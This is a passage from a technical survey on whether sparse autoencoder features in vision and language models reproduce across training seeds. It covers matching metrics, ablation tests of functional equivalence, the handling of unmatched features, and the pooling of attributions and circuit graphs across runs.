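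A reader who sees only "30% overlap" can't tell whether it came from shared starting weights or from a small dictionary. Li's smaller dictionaries, with 2,048 features instead of 16,384, reached 30.7% overlap between separate seeds after half as much training. A match rate should therefore be reported with the dictionary size, the training budget and what varied between the runs.

"Different seeds" can mean different starting weights, a different data order, or both. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that studies of SAE stability don't all vary the same things. Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, changed the starting weights and kept the data order fixed. In work on archetypal SAEs, the data order differed between runs, but every run started with the same decoder.

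An archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, constrains each decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The points are usually the centres of k-means clusters in the data, and each direction starts training at one of these centres. Two runs with the same data and k-means seed have the same centres, so they start with identical decoders, although their encoders differ. Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones, and attributed this to the constraint.

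Brzozowski and Chung tested this by tracking the distance between two runs during training, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They defined the distance as one minus the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run, averaged over features.

| SAE | Decoder at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal TopK | Same cluster centres in both runs | 0 |
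| Archetypal TopK | Random | about 0.35 |
| Ordinary TopK | Random | about 0.17 |

With the shared start, the distance was zero before training and stayed zero throughout. With random starts, both kinds of SAE converged, but the archetypal one did so about half as fast. The constraint therefore gave no advantage in this setting, and the reported stability came mostly from the shared start. Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilisation" for convergence from different starting points. Using a recurring feature as evidence about the model requires stabilisation, because agreement that existed before training was not learned from the data.

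They also found that the metric can be misleadingly high when the vectors at a layer have a large mean, as they often do. Features close to that mean have high cosines with each other regardless of how they differ. Subtracting the mean from the data reduced the average cosine between different cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002 for Pythia-160M, and from 0.30 to about zero for DINOv2.

We can work out what this does to a threshold. Suppose every feature is the sum of the same mean vector and an individual part perpendicular to it, and all features have the same length. If the mean supplies a share s of the squared length, and the individual parts of two features have cosine q, the features themselves have cosine

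s + (1 − s)q

With s = 0.36, a cosine of 0.7 requires q to be only 0.53, so a threshold of 0.7 is much more lenient than it looks. The average cosine between random pairs of features within one dictionary should be close to zero, so measuring it would reveal the problem. Ordinary SAEs are less prone to this problem because their decoder offset can represent the mean, leaving the features to represent deviations from it.

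### Removing a feature and, separately, its match

Features that pass these checks may still have different effects on the model, even though chance and a shared initialization don't explain their similar directions. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, longer training raised agreement between decoder directions, but agreement between activations and between functional effects lagged behind. The most direct test is to remove each feature from the model and compare the effects.

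Li did this with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into one vector for each of its patches. (DINOv2 learns from images alone, SigLIP from images with text.) His procedure had five steps:

1. Train five ReLU SAEs on the same layer, from five seeds.
2. Sample 128 features from each SAE and use the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines to find each one's match in the other four. This gives 640 × 4 = 2,560 pairs.
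3. Remove a feature by subtracting its contribution zⱼdⱼ from every vector at the layer, run the rest of the model, and record the change Δⱼ in the output.
4. Remove the match in the same way, using the second SAE's own activations, and record the change Δₖ.
5. Compare the two changes over 500 images that played no part in training or matching:

output error = Σ‖Δₖ − Δⱼ‖² / Σ‖Δⱼ‖²

A pair passes if the output error is at most 0.25, which means the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. If removing the match has the same effect at half the strength, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes. A match with no effect scores 1, and an unrelated match with an effect of the same size scores about 2. The tolerance is also convenient for pooling because the average of a passing pair's two changes differs from either one by at most a quarter of the first change's size.

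Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed, and then changed one thing at a time. He counts a match as strong if its decoder and encoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7, which resembles Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active per token | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
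| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

Moving to an earlier layer cut the pass rate from 41% to 12%, and halving the dictionary raised it to 70%. Changing the model made almost no difference. At layer 6 of DINOv2, raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the share of pairs that pass only from 7.5% to 16.3%. The results also hardly changed on another 500 images.

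No weak match passed in these three settings, so the strict rule rejected no pairs that would have passed, but it accepted many that failed. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. If a researcher had averaged attributions over all strong matches at that layer, about two in five of the pairs would have had clearly different effects.

Some features might fail because the other run has split them, so Li also replaced each feature with a combination of features from the second SAE. One method greedily picked up to eight features, each at its own strength. The other used ridge regression to fit a weight for every feature in the dictionary. With the greedy method, 304, 1,058 and 1,795 pairs passed in the three settings, almost exactly as many as with single matches. Slightly more passed with ridge regression, at 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among the thousands of weak matches, at most 11 in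 any setting failed as single matches but passed with ridge regression.

This result is surprising because the sparse maps could rebuild most decoder directions on Pythia-70M as sums of other directions. The models, SAEs and task all differ, though. A sparse map only has to match a feature's direction, while Li's replacement also has to be active on the right tokens with the right strength. Even when a feature's direction is a sum of other features' directions, a fixed weighting of their activations may not reproduce when the feature is active. Simple splitting, where the fragments add up to the original feature, can't explain many of the failures in these image models.

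The matches that passed were concentrated in certain features. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If each match had passed independently with a probability of 12%, the expected number would be 0.1. In the other two settings, the numbers were 211 and 368, compared with expected values of 19 and 153. Some features therefore keep their effect across seeds, while others rarely do. This helps with pooling, because a modest number of runs can identify a set of features whose effects can sensibly be averaged. On most of the SAEs, this set also reconstructed more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size.

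Li tried to test whether passing features also keep their meaning. He named a feature after an object category if at least half of the feature's activation fell within that category's outlines in the images. More than nine in ten features got no name, so he could not make the comparison he had planned. Among the named pairs, all 201 that passed had the same name in both runs, but so did 29 of the 30 that failed. Two features can both be correctly labeled "dog" and still change the model's output in different ways, so comparing labels is a poor substitute for testing whether the features do the same thing.

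### Predicting the result without running the later layers

The output test is expensive because it runs the rest of the model for each removed feature. The layer error avoids this, since it compares only what the two features add at the layer where the SAEs sit. It depends on the decoder cosine c, the activation similarity ρ and the ratio r of the match's root-mean-square activation to the feature's:

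layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Take two pairs that both have a decoder cosine of 0.95 and equally strong activations, so r = 1.

- If the activation similarity is 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.195, and the pair passes at a tolerance of 0.25.
- If the activation similarity is 0.8, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the pair fails.

Decoder cosines alone would not distinguish these pairs. Rescaling the match would not make the second pair pass. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², and for the second pair this is still 0.42. A pair can pass only if cρ is at least √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so if c and ρ are equal, both must be at least 0.93.

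The formula also shows how much absorption the tolerance allows. Suppose the match has the right direction and strength but is silent on inputs that hold a share φ of the feature's squared activation. Then c = 1, and both r and ρ equal √(1 − φ), so

layer error = 1 + (1 − φ) − 2(1 − φ) = φ

The layer error equals the absorbed share, so a tolerance of 0.25 accepts a match that misses up to a quarter of the squared activation. This is stricter than an activation similarity threshold of 0.7, which allows 51%. The 0.25 tolerance would still accept the 20% absorption in Chanin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, so pairs that pass need a separate check for absorption.

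Li compared the layer error with a rule that uses only the weights. The rule accepts a pair if its decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine is at least 0.71. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs each rule got wrong. The last row is a baseline that predicts the more common result for every pair.

| Wrong predictions | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 (3,072 features) |
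|---|---|---|---|
| Layer error at most 0.25 | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Both cosines above their thresholds | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Same prediction for every pair | 304 | 1,057 | 770 |

The layer-error rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. Li added it after seeing the main results, which is normally a reason for caution, but its advantage persisted on new images and on a second sample of features. On the new images, it was wrong for at most 42 pairs (1.6%).

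The cosine rule is better for averaging attributions than its totals suggest, because most of its mistakes were rejections of pairs that would have passed. Li notes that such a mistake only leaves a match unused, while accepting a bad pair lets a wrong result stand. Of the pairs the rule accepted in the three settings, only 4 of 255, 1 of 993 and 15 of 1,734 failed. However, its thresholds come from one layer of DINOv2 and may need adjusting elsewhere. The rule also can't detect misplaced encoder offsets or differences in scale, because it compares only directions.

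Both rules take far less compute than the output test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer error took 0.01 seconds per pair after one shared pass to the layer, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. For a dictionary of 6,144 matched pairs, that is about one minute instead of nearly two hours. Li suggests running the output test only where the two rules disagree. They disagreed on 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs, and 13 to 27 of the predictions for the remaining pairs were still wrong.

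One of those mistakes persisted with more data. On 250 images that Li had not used before, a pair in the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. The two features add nearly the same vectors at the layer, but the later part of the model amplifies the small difference between them. A test that measures only the layer error can't detect this. If a conclusion depends on a single pair, that pair should go through the full output test.

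### Tests on language models

Li's percentages apply to image models and can't be carried over to language models. The SAEs were also unusual because they trained for roughly 80 passes over only 4,000 images (about a million different vectors for DINOv2). Such repetition left almost no overlap between seeds in Li's language-model runs, so more varied data might raise the pass rates. But language-model SAEs are often much larger, and larger dictionaries tend to agree less.

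The test needs only small changes for text. Removing a feature at one token can affect every later token through attention, so the comparison should cover all later positions. The output compared could be the scores for the next word, or a single score if that is what the attributions explain. The error is a ratio of sums, so a few tokens with very large effects can dominate it. Reporting the error separately for several groups of texts would show whether this has happened.

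A similar test, substitution, removes one feature and puts the other in its place, instead of removing each separately. Suppose the two features contribute a and b at the layer, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the later part of the model. If the effects are small, substitution changes the output by about J(b − a). The difference between the two separate removals is about J(a − b), which has the same size. The tests therefore agree to first order and can differ only where the model is strongly nonlinear between the two inputs. Separate removals take less compute when each feature appears in many candidate pairs, because each removal can be reused for all of that feature's pairs, while substitution needs a new pass for every pair.

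Cao and colleagues work with language models and, according to Li, check matches by replacing one feature with the other. But their matches are between layers of one model rather than between training runs. The pairs range from neighbouring layers to the first and last layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Features at different layers can differ because the model has processed the information further by the later layer, so a replacement can fail for reasons that don't apply to two seeds at the same layer.

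The closest equivalent for separate seeds is *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it compares matching methods, including cosine matching and optimal transport, and judges the matches by ablation effects and substitution tests. They give no results, so their description doesn't show how often matched features in language models have the same effect.

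Anyone who pools language-model runs should therefore measure a pass rate for those runs, and a sample of features is enough. With 640 sampled features, Li's estimate of 12% at layer 6 had a 95% interval of about 10% to 14%, though this doesn't account for the choice of seeds. Repeating his design with 500 short texts would require up to (640 + 2,560) × 500 = 1.6 million passes through the later layers, about a tenth of the number needed to remove every feature in one run of 32,768. Researchers can then use the layer error to screen the rest of the dictionary, if it predicts the sampled results as well on text as it did on images.

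## Deciding what unmatched features mean

Every matching rule leaves some features without a partner, and under a strict rule these can be most of the dictionary. At least five explanations are possible:

| Explanation | What the other run contains | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing, because there is nothing to represent | On new text, removing the feature hardly worsens its own run's reconstruction |
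| A concept the other run missed | No features that carry this content | Adding the feature to the other run's reconstruction lowers the error |
| A different basis for the same subspace | Several features that together span the same directions | Adding the feature doesn't help, and its direction is a sum of the other run's unmatched features |
| A fragment of a split or absorbed feature | A broader or narrower feature, active on many of the same inputs | A transport plan or sparse map links the feature to one or a few others |
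| Too little training | An unfinished version of the feature | The match rate rises when both runs train for longer |

(A basis is a set of directions whose weighted sums give every vector in a subspace.)

These explanations can overlap, since a run may miss a concept because its training was short, but they call for different treatment. Noise features can safely be discarded, while a feature for a concept that another run missed belongs in the pooled result. If the runs found different bases, they learned the same subspace but not the same individual features.

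When a feature has no match, the simplest explanation to check is that the run was too short. Ghosh and colleagues found that strict match rates rose steeply with more data, so most unmatched features in a short run may just be undertrained. Even a feature that is easy to explain may be undertrained, because in several settings SAEs trained on less data had higher automatic interpretability scores than the reference trained on 500 million tokens. But longer training doesn't produce a match for every feature, because some features in the GPT-2 runs almost never reappeared even after the longest training.

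### Does the other run lack the content?

The stitching test of Leask and colleagues, which adds a feature from one run to another run's reconstruction, can separate a missed concept from content that the other run represents differently. Write r = x − x̂ for the part of x that the other run leaves unexplained. Adding the contribution zd changes the squared error by

‖r − zd‖² − ‖r‖² = z² − 2z(r · d)

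Averaged over tokens, this is negative only if the ratio

missing share = 𝔼[z(r · d)] / 𝔼[z²]

is above one half. The missing share is 1 if the other run leaves out the feature's whole contribution, and about 0 if it already reconstructs that contribution with other features. It is better to report the ratio than only whether the error fell, because a feature with 40% of its content missing would otherwise count as redundant.

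The share of added features that supply missing content also depends on how the SAEs were trained. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applied the test by adding features from an SAE with 65,536 features to one with 4,096. With ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, 73.8% of the added features lowered the error. Only 33.8% did with ordered SAEs, which learn to reconstruct x from the first few features alone and then from more and more of them.

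### Interpretable features found in only one run

Paulo and Belrose provide the main evidence that an unmatched feature can represent a concept the other runs missed. When they compared nine runs, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and some of these had good explanations.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. To score the explanation, the model used it to guess which of 200 other text sequences activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8. Features found in more runs tended to score higher, but a substantial share of those found in only one run also had high scores.

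In these two pairs, the features are each other's assigned partners but have little in common (scores in brackets):

| Cosine | Feature in run 1 | Feature in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases (0.865) | One or a few characters inside a longer word, often not in English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that connect clauses (0.46) |

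By contrast, both features in a pair with a cosine of 0.97 respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often", with scores of 0.94 and 0.99.

Paulo and Belrose chose the two poorly matched pairs for their high score in run 1 and low score in run 2. The pairs show that unmatched features can be interpretable, but not that they usually are. Nor do they show that run 2 lacks the concept. Run 2 could represent country names in court citations with one feature for legal citations and another for country names, and the Hungarian algorithm would still have to match the run 1 feature to some run 2 feature. A stitching test could settle this, but Paulo and Belrose did not run one. The explanation score alone is weak evidence, because features of SAEs trained on random models can score highly too.

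### Stable and unstable features across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues favour the explanation that unmatched features reflect a different basis. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. All runs used the same billion token vectors in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but about 52% of features were stable (a rate of at least 95%) and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%).

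| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which a feature is active, on average | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective rank, as a share of the layer's dimensions | 0.80–0.81 | 0.59–0.65 |

The explanations of unstable features mostly concern spelling, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The explanations of stable features more often concern what words do in a sentence, as in "the phrase 'no longer' and related negated continuations". The word counts cover only explanations that scored above 0.7. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features in 88 of 100 test cases.

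Effective rank measures roughly how many independent directions a set of vectors uses. Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size, so the lower value means that unstable features use fewer directions. These directions also recur across runs, since the main directions of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked about equally well on another.

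A synthetic experiment illustrates how this could happen. Each data vector was the sum of 8 out of 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more alike than random ones. Many different sets of features can cover a plane, and each run learned a different one.

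The researchers partly recovered the 20 directions by taking vectors on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracting the contributions of all the other features, and clustering what was left. But they had to know how many directions to look for, and using the recovered directions in the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the synthetic case. GPT-2's layer has 768 dimensions, so an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 is about 450 to 500 directions. A random subspace with 450 dimensions would already capture 59% of a vector's squared length on average, so agreement between subspaces this large is much less striking than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

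The proportion of unstable features also varies widely between settings. In GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features, it was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. Across all the models and sizes tested, it ranged from 0.5% in Gemma-2-2B to 47% in Pythia-160M. This variation and Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule can account for the gap between their 35% and the 10% in the main GPT-2 experiment.

### Curved concepts

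One reason a model might have such shared subspaces is that some concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B lie along smooth curves or surfaces. An SAE can represent a curve with a few features active everywhere on it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, SAEs mixed the two. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds can therefore produce different but equally valid sets of features.

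Whether such features count as unmatched depends on the similarity measure. Suppose one run covers a circle with twelve evenly spaced features, and another run's twelve features lie halfway between them. Each feature is 15 degrees from its two nearest neighbours in the other run, which gives a decoder cosine of 0.97, so every feature has a match by direction at a threshold of 0.7. But if each feature is active only on its own twelfth of the circle, with constant strength, its activation similarity with either neighbour is 0.5, and no feature has a match by activation at the same threshold.

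### Weak average effects and rare behaviour

If unstable features are alternative descriptions of shared content, losing one should do little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features (setting their activations to zero). They masked a random sample of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are less active. At the average rates in the table, the unstable sample had about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable one. Even so, masking the stable sample did much more damage. Masking the unstable sample reduced the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on the model's next-word predictions.

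This is good evidence that unstable features matter little on average, but an average can hide a large effect on rare inputs. A feature's contribution to the average loss is its activation frequency times its effect when active. Suppose one feature is active on 1 token in 100,000 and masking it raises the loss there by 2. Another is active on 1 token in 100 and masking it raises the loss there by 0.01. The average effects are 0.00002 and 0.0001, so the common feature looks five times as important, even though the rare one has 200 times the effect where it is active. A study of how the model handles a rare kind of request should therefore measure the effect of masking on texts that contain such requests.

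A weak average effect is also not evidence of noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from recurring features and trained it further, some features moved towards directions that reappeared less often. This would have been unlikely if those directions were useless for reconstruction.

Unmatched features can also have large effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features in GPT-2 by how much the loss rose when each was set to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. This happened because a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the layer, and each run builds that direction from a different set of features. The features' other components cancel, as in the earlier example of data on a single line.

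Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and leaves the model with a large component that should not be there. In four models, removing only the parts of the top features outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The large effects therefore came mostly from broken cancellation and were not evidence that the other run had missed 47 important concepts.

This is an extreme case of different bases for the same content. A simple remedy is to exclude features whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01 before ranking the rest. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 had a match. The problem did not arise in the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. It is unclear why the masking experiment on GPT-2 found no comparable damage from unstable features, though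 the two studies used different layers, dictionary sizes and texts.

Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19). Therefore, neither a missing match nor a large effect is enough to classify an individual feature.

### Where the runs disagree most

Suvorikova and colleagues measured which features in a dictionary account for the disagreement between runs. They ranked features by activation energy (the average squared activation) on neutral text, then split them into strongest, middle and weakest groups with 50%, 40% and 10% of the total energy. They used transport plans to measure disagreement on other texts. Across six combinations of model and dictionary size, the strongest group accounted for 16% to 29% of the total transport cost and the weakest for 28% to 40%. Disagreement per unit of energy was therefore at least 4.8 times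 as high in the weakest group as in the strongest.

The ranges come from averages over five runs and have no confidence intervals. Part of the cost comes from the entropy penalty rather than from real disagreement. The result still matters for pooling because total disagreement can be low even when the runs agree poorly on most of the low-energy features.

### Why dropping unmatched features biases the result

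Dropping unmatched features can do harm because they are not a random sample of the dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the cosine between matched features rose steadily with activation frequency. One possible reason comes from a synthetic experiment in which they gave an SAE 80 features to represent 800 true directions, divided into ten groups of 80 that occurred with different frequencies. The number of features that went to a group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group, with 34% of the data, would receive about 36 of the 80 features, and the rarest, with 3.4%, would receive fewer than two. Different runs would then have little chance of choosing the same directions from the rarest group.

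Dropping unmatched features also biases the remaining set toward common features. Suppose half of a run's features are common and half are rare, and 90% of the common ones but only 30% of the rare ones have a match. Dropping the unmatched features raises the share of common features from 50% to 75%. Song and colleagues warn that consistency measures may favour frequent patterns over rare but important ones, such as features for minority groups or languages with little training data.

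Discarding unmatched features can remove frequently active features as well as rare ones. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the most active features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least active had none, but many unmatched features were active more often than the average among features found in every run. The match rate is therefore worth reporting separately for several frequency bands.

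Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". It works well as a null check, because SAEs trained on a random model had few stable features. As a filter, it can find features that do not depend on the seed, but it would also remove real concepts that most runs miss. An audit for rare dangerous behaviour should not discard features just because they are unstable across seeds.

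### Why a missing feature is not a zero

Another option is to keep an unmatched feature and give it an attribution of zero in every run that lacks it. Suppose there are ten runs. A common feature has an attribution of 1 in all ten, and a rare feature has an attribution of 2 in the three runs where it appears.

| Treatment | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Drop features that are missing from any run | 1 | Absent |
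| Score missing features as zero | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average over the runs that have the feature, and give the count | 1 (10 of 10 runs) | 2 (3 of 10 runs) |

The average of 0.6 is the feature's attribution in the runs where it exists (2) multiplied by the share of runs that have it (0.3). A feature with an attribution of 0.6 in every run would have the same average, so the average doesn't show whether an effect is strong but represented separately in only a few runs, or weak but represented separately in all of them.

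An attribution of zero is correct if a run has a matching feature that is inactive on the text, but if the run has no matching feature, the attribution is undefined. The content that the feature represents may still affect the output through the run's other features, or it may be in the part of x that the run doesn't reconstruct. Subtracting the feature's contribution zd from x and running the rest of the model measures the effect directly. This uses only the run that has the feature, so the result can't be zero just because other runs lack it.

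### A rule for reporting unmatched features

Enter a zero only when a matching feature exists and is inactive. Otherwise, mark the value as missing. If an unmatched feature's attribution is large enough to include in its own run's explanation, list it separately with:

- the number of runs that have a counterpart, the number searched and the matching rule
- its activation frequency, and its attribution in each run that has it
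- its missing share in the other runs, and whether a sparse map or transport plan links it to several features
- the most likely explanation, or "undecided" if the tests disagree

Reporting the share of each run's total absolute attribution that belongs to unmatched features shows how much they matter to the result as a whole. Absolute values prevent positive and negative attributions from cancelling. If unmatched features make up 60% of the dictionary but only 5% of the attribution on the texts being studied, leaving them out of the average changes little for those texts. If they account for 40% of the attribution, the average describes only part of the explanation, however closely the matched features agree.

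## Pooling attributions and circuits over matched features

In the running example, a one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and the two Monday features with each other. Averaging the attributions for the dog text over these pairs gives a better result than averaging by feature number, but it is still wrong:

| Pair | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (animal), B2 (animal, silent on dogs) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
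| A2 (dog), B3 (dog and animal) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A3 (Monday), B1 (Monday) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Monday" no longer receives attribution for a text that never mentions it. But "dog" now ranks above "animal", the reverse of run A, because B3 covers both features and the matching can assign it to only one of them. The total is still 3, so checking it would not reveal the reversal.

A sparse map avoids this by splitting B3 between run A's features. On the dog text, B3 contributes √2 · B3 = A1 + A2 to the reconstruction. The A1 part has an attribution of 2 and the A2 part has 1. Run B therefore gives (2, 1, 0) for animal, dog and Monday, the same as run A, so the average is also (2, 1, 0). For any two runs, the steps are to fit D_B ≈ D_A M, multiply run B's activations by M, and multiply each resulting entry by the slope of the output along the corresponding direction of run A.

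This result depends on choosing run A as the reference. With run B as the reference, the two runs still agree, but the attribution is 3 for "dog and animal" and zero for "animal, silent on dogs". Both explanations are correct, although the effect has two causes in run A's features and only one in run B's. Using run B as the reference also requires a negative weight, because A2 = √2 · B3 − B2. If the map allows only non-negative weights, run A's attributions become 2 for B2 and 1.5 for B3, and the total rises to 3.5.

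The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both runs reconstruct the dog text perfectly, and only one combination of run A's three directions produces that reconstruction. Any run with a perfect reconstruction would therefore give (2, 1, 0), whatever features it had learned. Real dictionaries have more features than the layer has dimensions, so more than one combination can produce the same reconstruction, and the result also depends on how the map was fitted. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with another run as the reference and report only what both versions support.

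### Why edges survive less often than nodes

A node in a circuit needs one match in another run, an edge needs two, and a path through three nodes needs three. If a share p of the features at each layer have a match, and matches at different layers are independent, then p² of the edges and p³ of the three-node paths survive. Paulo and Belrose's match rates would give:

| Features with a match | Edges with both ends matched | Three-node paths with every node matched |
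|---|---|---|
| 42% (Pythia-160M) | 18% | 7% |
| 30% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 9% | 3% |

These figures are illustrative, because Paulo and Belrose matched features rather than circuits, and the calculation assumes that matches at the two layers are independent. Without that assumption, a match rate of 42% at both layers is compatible with any edge survival rate from 0% to 42%.

The match rate also varies widely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on up to a billion tokens at three sparsity levels. At the largest budget, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256. By the same calculation, edge survival would be 41%, 31% and close to zero.

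The nodes of a circuit may match across runs more often than the dictionary's features as a whole, because attribution favours strongly active features and frequently active features match more often. Reproducibility is also concentrated in certain features, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of other runs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment. If the next layer were similar, about 27% of edges would connect two such features. Both ends of each of these edges would reappear together in at least 90% of runs, so a pooled circuit could rely on them. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that instability generally falls with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, so the later parts of a circuit should lose fewer edges.

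Circuit nodes may also match less often across runs. In the GPT-2 experiment on massive activations, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the loss had no match in another run. Paths that start at the input also pass through the earliest layers, where Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs.

Far fewer features may match in graphs built from transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their initialisation seed and looked for features with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000, or roughly 2%, recurred. In most configurations, more than half of the shared features were "neuron features", which in effect copy a single neuron of the original model. Shared features account for more than 2% of activations, because neuron features are active more often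 than their number suggests. Still, a circuit pooled over transcoder seeds might consist largely of connections between the model's own neurons, which a researcher could study without training any dictionary.

An edge can have different weights in two runs even when the features at both ends are matched. Its weight depends on the upstream feature's decoder direction and the downstream feature's encoder row, so those vectors have to agree across runs. Suppose the block between the layers passes vectors through unchanged, and let d and u be perpendicular unit vectors. If an upstream feature has decoder direction d and a downstream feature has encoder row (d − u)/√2, the edge between them has weight 0.71. In another run, the upstream feature's match has decoder direction 0.70d + 0.71u. Its cosine with d is 0.70, enough to pass the usual threshold, but its edge to the same downstream feature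 has a weight of about zero.

### Transferring a whole graph between runs

Li proves that one run's attribution graph can be computed from another's without pairing any features. Recall that the graph between two layers is W = EJD. The matrix of derivatives J belongs to the model, so it is the same for both runs at a given token. Suppose sparse maps M and N rewrite run A's vectors exactly in terms of run B's:

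D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B

Substituting these into run A's graph gives

W_A = E_A J D_A = N (E_B J D_B) M = N W_B M

The two runs can have dictionaries of different sizes. Each edge of run A becomes a weighted sum of edges in run B, with one term for each pair of upstream and downstream features that the maps use. One-to-one matching is the special case in which every feature has at most one counterpart. Among the vectors that Li's maps fitted within tolerance, the median decoder direction needed five vectors from the other run and the median encoder row needed two, so one edge would correspond to about ten edges in the other run.

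Real maps are not exact. If ΔD and ΔE are the parts of D_A and E_A that the maps fail to reproduce, the error in the transferred graph is

W_A − N W_B M = ΔE J D_A + N E_B J ΔD

The first term comes from the encoder and the second from the decoder. Since the encoder rows fitted much worse than the decoder directions, the first term probably accounts for more of the error.

Li measured the error on the six Pythia-70M seeds whose maps he had fitted, with 32 of 16,384 features active per token. The seeds gave 30 ordered pairs of runs. For each pair, Li transferred the graph at 1,024 tokens that had played no part in training and computed

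reconstruction score = 1 − (summed squared error) / (summed squared weights of run A's graph)

A perfect transfer scores 1, and predicting that every edge is zero scores 0.

| Part of run A's graph to reproduce | Part of run B's graph used | One-to-one matching | Sparse maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | All features | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Active features | All features | not reported | 0.85 |
| Active features | Active features | 0.36 | 0.47 |

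On the whole graph, one-to-one matching reproduces about a fifth of the squared weights. Letting several features share a counterpart raises the score only to 0.25. Most of the improvement comes from combining features. With at most 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 vectors per feature, the scores are 0.34, 0.40, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.57. The score is still rising at 32, so part of the correspondence is spread over many features and would be hard to explain.

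The second row is more encouraging. A circuit for a particular text uses only the features active on that text, and sparse maps reproduce 85% of the squared weights between them. Active features tend to be common ones, which agree better across runs, and this may explain why they transfer much better than the graph as a whole. But reaching 85% requires every feature of run B, including the thousands that are inactive at that token. When Li left out the inactive features, as most published graphs do, the score fell to 0.47 and the advantage over one-to-one matching shrank to 0.11.

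### Features just below the cutoff

For graphs restricted to active features, the theorem holds only if the maps give no weight to features that are inactive in run B. The running example violates this condition. With the output as a downstream score, A1's edge to it has weight 2. B2 has the same direction as A1, so its edge also has weight 2, and the transfer is exact. On the dog text, however, B2 is inactive and is left out of run B's graph, so A1's transferred edge drops from 2 to 0.

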